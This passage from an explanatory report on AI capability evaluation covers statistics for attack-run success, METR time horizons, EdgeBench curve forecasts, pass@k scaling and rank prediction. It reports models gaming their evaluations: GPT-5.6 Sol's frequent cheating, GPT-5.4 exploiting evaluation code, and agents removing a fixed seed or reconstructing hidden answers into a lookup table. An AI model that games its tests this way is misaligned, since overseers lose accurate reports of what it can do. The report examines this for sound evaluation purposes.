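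Completing six of ten runs rather than three is weak evidence that a model is more capable. The 95% confidence intervals are 26% to 88% for six in ten and 7% to 65% for three in ten, which overlap widely. If two models had the same success rate and completed nine of twenty runs between them, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur 37% of the time. A model would need nine completions in ten for its lead over a model with three to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

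The result still favours the newer Mythos. If every success rate from 0 to 100% is considered equally likely for each model before testing, there is about a 90% chance that Mythos has the higher rate. If the true rates are 60% and 30%, testers would need about 42 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reporting how many steps each run completed would add information, because a run that fails at the last step currently counts the same as one that fails at the first.

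The same arithmetic applies to the two versions of Mythos, so AISI's counts alone can't establish that the newer one is better. But Epoch AI found the earlier version very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and the newer one much better at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). Some people had judged Mythos by tests of the earlier version, and many of the benchmarks in use were too close to saturation to show much difference. Newer benchmarks that were further from saturation revealed the gap.

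All three models have completed the attack more than once, so the task is within reach of each of them by the definition McFadyen and colleagues use. It is still unclear how reliably they complete it. If GPT-5.5's true success rate is 30%, three independent attempts give it a 66% chance of at least one completion, slightly more than a single attempt by a model with a 60% rate. Repeated attempts can make up for a lower success rate in this way only if failures are harmless. In a real network, a failed attack could alert the defenders.

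### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate. On METR's usual software tasks, Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested in its standard agent harness. R&D World reported that the result depended on how METR counted the runs in which Sol cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon |
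|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

Under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Under either of the other two rules, it is far ahead of Opus 4.6. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article, gives OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours if its exploits count as successes. Sol's horizon is therefore about twice GPT-5.4's under the usual rule and at least twenty times as long if cheating counts as success.

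A model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to complete it honestly. The cheating runs can therefore be treated like the unfinished answers in Jiang and colleagues' data, with 11.3 and 270 hours as the extremes. That range is so wide that it shows almost nothing about what Sol can do without cheating.

Leaving the runs out meant assuming that Sol would have done as well on them as on the rest. It also removed much of the evidence on the longest tasks, which matter most for estimating a long horizon. The confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

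Applying the usual rule to every model keeps the scoring equal, and the rule suits someone who needs honest work. But it can understate a model's capability ceiling, because it penalises the model for choosing a shortcut even when it could have done the task properly. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks, much as METR recommends for failures with an easy fix, would be more informative. That could be expensive if a model keeps finding new loopholes.

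### Maximum effort or equal tokens

In June 2026, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-5.4 had similar scores when each ran at maximum effort but very different scores when they used equal numbers of tokens. Comparing models at maximum effort can hide progress if the older model needs many more tokens to reach a similar score.

This is a good argument against judging progress by the highest published scores alone, but it doesn't show which model has the higher ceiling. The next table applies the EdgeBench formula, with β = 1 and tokens in place of time, to a hypothetical older model and two versions of a hypothetical newer one. The older model uses 40 million tokens at maximum effort, while both versions of the newer one stop at 10 million.

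| | Older model | Newer, same ceiling | Newer, higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptote | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Tokens to reach half of it | 4 million | 1 million | 2.4 million |
| Score at 4 million tokens | 40 | 64 | 56 |
| Score at maximum effort | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Score at 40 million tokens | 73 | 78 | 85 |

Both newer models fit Brown's description because they tie with the older model at maximum effort and lead clearly at equal tokens. One is only more efficient, and its lead would shrink with more tokens. The other would stay about ten points ahead. Testers would have to let the newer model run past its usual stopping point to tell which case they have. Someone paying for tokens would prefer the newer model in either case.

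### Three remedies and their costs

One response is to raise the budget until scores plateau. This comes closest to measuring a ceiling, and it treats slow models fairly if testers wait long enough. But it can be prohibitively expensive. Giving each of the five models in the Erdős test $220,000 would cost $1.1 million, and Astra's additional solutions suggest that even this might not reach a plateau. A plateau may also reflect the limits of the harness rather than the model. A tester who kept paying for Standard runs on ARC-AGI-3 could have found a stable score for Astra far below its score in the adapter.

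Another option is to publish performance curves at matched budgets, as AISI prefers. Readers can then see whether a trailing model is catching up, and nobody has to choose the right budget in advance. This is also expensive. ARC Prize's twelve scores for Astra cost about $359,000 in total, with only one run per score, and a fair comparison would need similar data for every rival.

It is also unclear which resource testers should hold equal across models. Companies' models divide text into tokens differently, and a token from a large model usually takes more computation than one from a small model. In the ScienceIDE tests, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote tokens much faster than Astra, so a token limit would have hurt it much more than a time limit. Matching dollars avoids this problem but makes the results depend on the companies' pricing. ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices, so a price cut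 would make a model look more efficient even if the model itself hadn't changed.

Even equal spending in the same harness doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 59.3% at extra-high effort for $37,317 and 17.5% at low effort for $38,166. Low effort probably didn't save money because less reasoning per move led to more moves. Matching models by cost alone could therefore make Astra look strong or weak, depending on the effort setting chosen. Curves of score against budget should at least use each model's best setting at each budget, and they are more informative if they show tokens, time and money separately.

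The cheapest option is to test every model on a small budget and project its score at a larger one. Testers could then afford to include more models and repeat more runs, but early scores may not be enough to predict later ones. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort, 17.5% with low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, so a projection from the first two settings would have pointed downwards. The four models with zeros on the Erdős problems had no upward trend to project. Projections also carry forward any handicap in the harness, so a curve fitted to Sol's Standard runs would not have shown how much Sol gained from keeping its reasoning. For models whose scores are already rising, testers can check projections only where somebody has paid for the longer runs.

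## Tests of forecasting late scores from early ones

In *EdgeBench*, ByteDance's Seed group fitted its curve to each model's average score over the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict the model's scores for the rest of a 12-hour run. The root-mean-square error was below one point on a 100-point scale for all five models. If such forecasts also worked over much longer periods, testers could compare models' ceilings without paying for the long runs.

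The 134 tasks come from science, software engineering, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. On the tasks with recorded human effort, experts needed 57 hours on average. Each model attempted every task three times, which gives 402 curves per model. The study took about 38,000 hours of agent time. Agents could submit their work to a separate judge, which ran hidden tests and returned a score or a diagnosis. The harness also scored snapshots of the work at regular intervals without telling the agent. It restarted agents that crashed and kept them from stopping early, so a flat stretch in a curve is less likely to mean that the agent quit.

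### Less than one doubling

Twelve hours is less than double 6.5 hours, and the five models gained only 2.0 to 4.5 points between six and twelve hours.

A much cruder forecast does about as well. It is a straight line through a model's scores at four and six hours, extended to twelve hours, with time on a logarithmic axis. The table compares this forecast with the measured score and with the forecast from a line through the scores at two and four hours.

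| Model | Measured at 12 hours | Line from 4 and 6 hours | Line from 2 and 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.4 | 48.6 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.3 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.0 | 32.2 | 33.1 |

The straight line through the scores at 4 and 6 hours also predicts the published scores at 8, 10 and 12 hours with a root-mean-square error below one point for every model. That line rises forever, yet it passes roughly the same test as a formula that levels off, so passing the test is very weak evidence about where a ceiling lies, or even that there is one.

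The S-shaped curve does fit the complete runs better, with an error of 0.390 points compared with 0.717 for a straight line. The last column of the table also shows that the line is less accurate when extrapolated further, with a forecast for Opus that was off by five points.

The group also ran some agents for longer, using four models on 80 tasks for 28 hours and two models on 18 tasks for 72 hours. The formula fitted these curves closely too (R² was at least 0.993), but these fits used the complete curves, so they didn't test forecasting. Predicting hour 72 from the first 12 hours would be a much harder test, since it covers about 2.6 doublings, compared with between one and one and a half for the forecasts in the ScaleRL training experiments.

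### Fitted ceilings that reverse the order

The table gives the fitted values for the 12-hour runs. The last column is each model's 12-hour score as a share of its fitted ceiling, which shows how much the ceiling depends on the part of the curve that nobody has measured.

| Model | 12-hour score | Smax | tmid (hours) | β | Share of Smax reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3 | 55 | 0.8 | 0.93 | 93% |
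| GPT-5.5 | 48.4 | 60 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.3 | 52 | 1.2 | 0.49 | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.4 | 63 | 4.8 | 0.44 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.0 | 34 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 91% |

Ranking the models by Smax moves GLM-5.1 from fourth place to first and Opus from first to third. Four of the ten pairs swap order. According to these curves, GLM would pass GPT-5.4 after about a day, Opus after about two weeks, and GPT-5.5 after about three months. GPT-5.5 would pass Opus after a little over two days. These times are approximate because the published parameters are rounded.

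GLM's first place is not credible as a prediction. Its curve would take about 700 hours to reach 90% of its supposed ceiling, and the group observed only 12 hours. Fitted to GLM's scores at two, four and eight hours, an EdgeBench curve has an asymptote of 66 and a Weibull curve has an asymptote of 51, but both predict 37.5 at twelve hours, almost exactly the measured 37.4. The Weibull curve would put GLM's ceiling level with those calculated earlier for Opus (51.7) and GPT-5.5 (51.0).

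GLM's published four-hour score of 30.4 is rounded, and the exact value could be anywhere from 30.35 to 30.45. Rounding alone can move the asymptote of the EdgeBench curve from 74 to 61, but it changes the 12-hour forecast by less than 0.2 points, so an accurate 12-hour forecast provides almost no evidence about GLM's ceiling. DeepSeek's low ceiling is better supported because its measured curve has already flattened considerably, though this estimate, like GLM's, applies only to this protocol.

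The study's other main result, that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months, concerns early progress. The group chose 18 tasks on which models had similar first scores and measured how much each model gained in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5. A newer model can do much better on this measure by reaching the same ceiling sooner. GLM has the highest fitted ceiling in the table but the second-lowest score at two hours.

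### Progress as a spreading network

A good theory of why the curve has its shape would be a reason to trust the curve beyond the data. The group proposes one in which a task's score is made up of many small units joined in a network, and unlocking one unit makes its neighbours easier to unlock. For example, getting a program to run makes it possible to find the next bug.

The score grows where unlocked units border locked ones. Let x be the unlocked share of the attainable score. If the network has no strong bottlenecks, the total influence across this boundary is roughly proportional to x(1 − x). Progress is therefore slow at first, when little is unlocked, and at the end, when little remains locked.

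The theory measures time logarithmically because it assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching by a constant factor. If the first level takes one hour and each later level takes twice as long as the one before, an agent finishes the first four levels after 1, 3, 7 and 15 hours. Equal steps in difficulty then correspond to roughly equal steps in log time, which gives

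dx / d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

The solution is x = 1 / (1 + (tmid/t)^β). Multiplying it by Smax gives the EdgeBench formula.

One experiment supports the idea that progress builds on itself. On 17 tasks, Opus scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, while the best of six two-hour attempts that each started from scratch averaged 36.1. Luck across repeated attempts therefore doesn't explain the continuous run's score on its own. But each two-hour attempt also had to repeat the early work, and the same advantage would also follow from many other theories of cumulative progress.

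The step from single tasks to the average is less convincing. If an agent has finished half of the tasks and made no progress on the other half because those need a much longer run, the average x is 0.5. The formula predicts the fastest growth at that point, but the average is not growing. The derivation avoids this problem by assuming that tasks reach their halfway points at similar times and advance at similar speeds. That assumption looks doubtful, because the project page for *EdgeBench* describes some tasks that plateau early and others that stay flat until a late breakthrough.

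If tasks differ this much, the average may still be smooth and S-shaped, but tmid and β describe the mixture of tasks and depend on how long the runs last. The group acknowledges this, and also that longer runs may bring new units within reach, which would raise Smax.

The paper also says that its data can't separate the leading formulas, and it bases its choice of formula on the mechanism. In principle, the formulas can be told apart by where the score grows fastest in log time, which is at 50% of the ceiling for the EdgeBench curve, about 37% for the Gompertz curve and 63% for the Weibull curve. But checking this requires knowing the ceiling, which is uncertain.

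### What the average smooths away

The formula fits the curves more closely as the group averages over more tasks. A forecast for one task would probably be far less reliable. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent had to reconstruct the first detected gravitational-wave signal from raw data. Its score rose from 47.1 to 52.3 between the first and fourth hours. In the next hour it jumped to 59.7, because the agent had worked out that its model of the two black holes was the main source of error and recalibrated it. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the best score by at least 0.1 points. A tester could not have predicted from the first four hours of scores when the jump would come or how large it would be.

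Best-so-far scoring also helps the forecast, because it removes every decline, but it can make luck look like progress. During development, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack removed a fixed random seed because more variable results gave it a better chance of one high score. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, and its mean was 484. On a fluid-dynamics task, another agent used feedback from more than 400 submissions to reconstruct the hidden answers and scored 100% with a lookup table. The best legitimate solution scored 16.5%. The group revised or excluded the tasks where it found such problems, but similar jumps could occur in any long run with detailed feedback.

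Forecasts also assume that conditions stay the same. GPT-5.4's curve diverged from its forecast, possibly because its service became less reliable after about six hours. Outages may therefore partly explain both the model's fitted ceiling of 52 and the prediction that GLM would overtake it after a day.

### From a few attempts to thousands

Forecasts of pass@k have a firmer mathematical basis because the attempts are independent. On a single task with success rate p, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially as k grows. If p is 10%, 100 attempts will all fail about 0.003% of the time.

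The average failure rate across a benchmark often falls much more slowly than the failure rate on a single task. It follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the failure rate by the same factor. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute this to how success rates are distributed across tasks. The easy tasks are soon solved, and the remaining failures come from a small number of tasks with very low success rates.

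A beta distribution makes this concrete. It assumes that success rates across tasks have a density proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1), so the average single-attempt score is a/(a + b) and

pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function. For large k, the failure rate falls in proportion to k^(−a), so the long-run trend depends on a, which describes how many tasks have success rates near zero. The next table applies the formula to two hypothetical models. The leader has a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, and the trailing model has a = 1 and b = 9.

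| Attempts | Leader (%) | Trailing model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| 20 | 68.8 | 69.0 |
| 100 | 80.7 | 91.7 |
| 1,000 | 90.3 | 99.1 |

The model that leads on single attempts solves many tasks easily, but it also has more tasks than the other model on which it almost never succeeds. A tester could predict that the two models' scores would cross at 20 attempts from how each model's successes were spread across tasks, but not from the single-attempt scores alone.

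Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) estimate that spread in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The simplest method fits a line to the observed pass@k values on logarithmic axes, which they find unreliable when data are scarce. They instead fit the beta distribution to the number of successes on each task. If a task has c successes in n attempts, the fit uses the probability

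C(n, c) × B(a + c, b + n − c) / B(a, b)

and looks for the a and b that make all the counts together most likely. They also give more of the sampling budget to harder tasks. This makes sense because a task that the model solves half the time hardly affects pass@1,000, and further attempts at it add little to the forecast.

The forecast is still unreliable when some tasks have no successes. Suppose a model easily solves 80 of 100 tasks and fails all 100 attempts at each of the other 20. If those 20 are impossible for it, pass@10,000 will be 80%. If it solves each of them once in 2,000 attempts on average, pass@10,000 will be 99.9%, and the chance of seeing no success in the 2,000 attempts across those 20 tasks is 37%. The two forecasts differ by about 20 points, but the data provide little evidence for one over the other.

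A fitted beta distribution assumes that every task has some chance of success, so predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Two models with very different abilities would therefore have the same ceiling. Adding a share of impossible tasks removes this flaw, but that share is as hard to estimate here as in the cure models. The beta forecast is best suited to predicting pass@k for a stated number of attempts not too far beyond those already made.

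A curve built from independent attempts also shouldn't be used to forecast one long run. The continuous Opus run beat the best of six restarts by 6.9 points, so such a curve would have predicted too low a score.

### Bounds on the effort a task will need

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* instead forecasts how many interactions an agent will need to succeed at a task. Its method, PROBE, gives an upper bound on that number before the agent starts. If the target is 90%, the bound should hold for at least 90% of tasks on average.

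Users often stop a run before it succeeds or reaches the bound, so nobody knows whether the bound was right. PROBE continues a random selection of these stopped runs. If a run had a one-in-four chance of being continued and its bound proves too low, PROBE counts that error four times to account for similar errors in the runs it didn't continue. It also uses an estimated error rate for the unobserved runs, with a correction that keeps the result unbiased even if the estimate is poor. It raises later bounds when a bound was too low and lowers them when a bound was high enough. In tests on software engineering, document retrieval and instruction following, PROBE's bounds were tighter than a calibrated baseline's, and their coverage was closer to the target.

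The guarantee holds only on average over the whole stream of tasks, which limits its use for comparing models. If 80% of tasks are easy and the bound always holds for them, it can fail on half of the hard ones and still hold for 90% of tasks overall. The stream may also mix several models, so the bounds could be right 95% of the time for one and 85% for another. Even if model A's bound is lower than model B's, A may not finish first, because either model may finish well below its bound.

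Impossible tasks also limit the method, which treats the time to success as infinite when an agent would never succeed. If 15% of tasks are impossible, finite bounds can cover at most 85% of tasks. A tester therefore can't use the bound to determine whether an unfinished task is slow or impossible.

The proof also guarantees less than the headline target. It limits how far coverage can fall short, and the guaranteed minimum reaches the target only under an extra condition. With 1,000 tasks, a 10% minimum probability of continuing a run and 95% confidence, the allowance for chance alone is about 25 percentage points. It shrinks to about 2.5 points after 100,000 tasks. The main method's budget guarantee covers only expected spending, so actual spending can exceed the budget.

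### Predicting which model will lead

A forecast can be accurate for each model and still name the wrong leader. To predict the order, the error in the difference between two forecasts has to be smaller than the gap. If each forecast has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and the two errors have correlation r, the chance of getting the order right is

Φ(g / (σ√(2(1 − r))))

where g is the forecast gap and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table assumes independent errors.

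| Forecast gap | σ = 1 point | σ = 3 points | σ = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64% | 55% | 51% |
| 2 points | 92% | 68% | 56% |
| 5 points | over 99% | 88% | 64% |

A forecast error of one point is small enough to rank most pairs of models in *EdgeBench* correctly at twelve hours, where the smallest gap is the 1.9 points between GPT-5.4 and GLM. The fitted ceilings of GLM and GPT-5.5 are three points apart, and GLM's could plausibly be wrong by ten or more, so their predicted order is little better than chance.

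Errors that the models share don't affect their ranking. If every forecast is five points too high, the order is still right. This is one reason ranking by the latest score can work better than an elaborate forecast, as Wistuba and Pedapati found for partly trained networks.

*EdgeBench* doesn't test whether its curves can predict a change of leader, because the five models finish in the same order they had at two hours. A forecast of no change would have been right about all ten pairs without any curve fitting. All the crossings that the curves predict come after the 12-hour runs end. The 28-hour runs could provide a first check on GLM and GPT-5.4 if they include both models, but they cover only 80 of the tasks.

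Differences in protocol also cause error, and their effects can be larger than the gaps between models' scores. The group ran Opus mainly with a context window (the text a model can consider at once) of a million tokens, while the other models' harnesses compacted their history at 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. On 42 tasks, the smaller window lowered Opus's 12-hour score by 4.4 points, more than its overall lead of 2.9 over GPT-5.5. In another comparison, on 14 tasks, asking GPT-5.4 to set itself a goal and keep it active raised its average from 26.1 to 31.8, though some of those results rest on fewer than three runs. GPT-5.5 gained only 0.5 points from the same change. A curve fitted under one protocol can't account for such shifts, so even a perfect forecast of the scores could put a different model first than a better-matched test would.

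A useful test of rank forecasts would need many pairs that change order after the forecast, and would have to compare the curves' forecasts with the simple prediction that nothing changes. In Prime Intellect's long research runs, 12% of pairs swapped after the first day, so that prediction was right 88% of the time. A forecaster who was right 85% of the time on the same pairs would have done worse than one who assumed the 24-hour ranking would hold.
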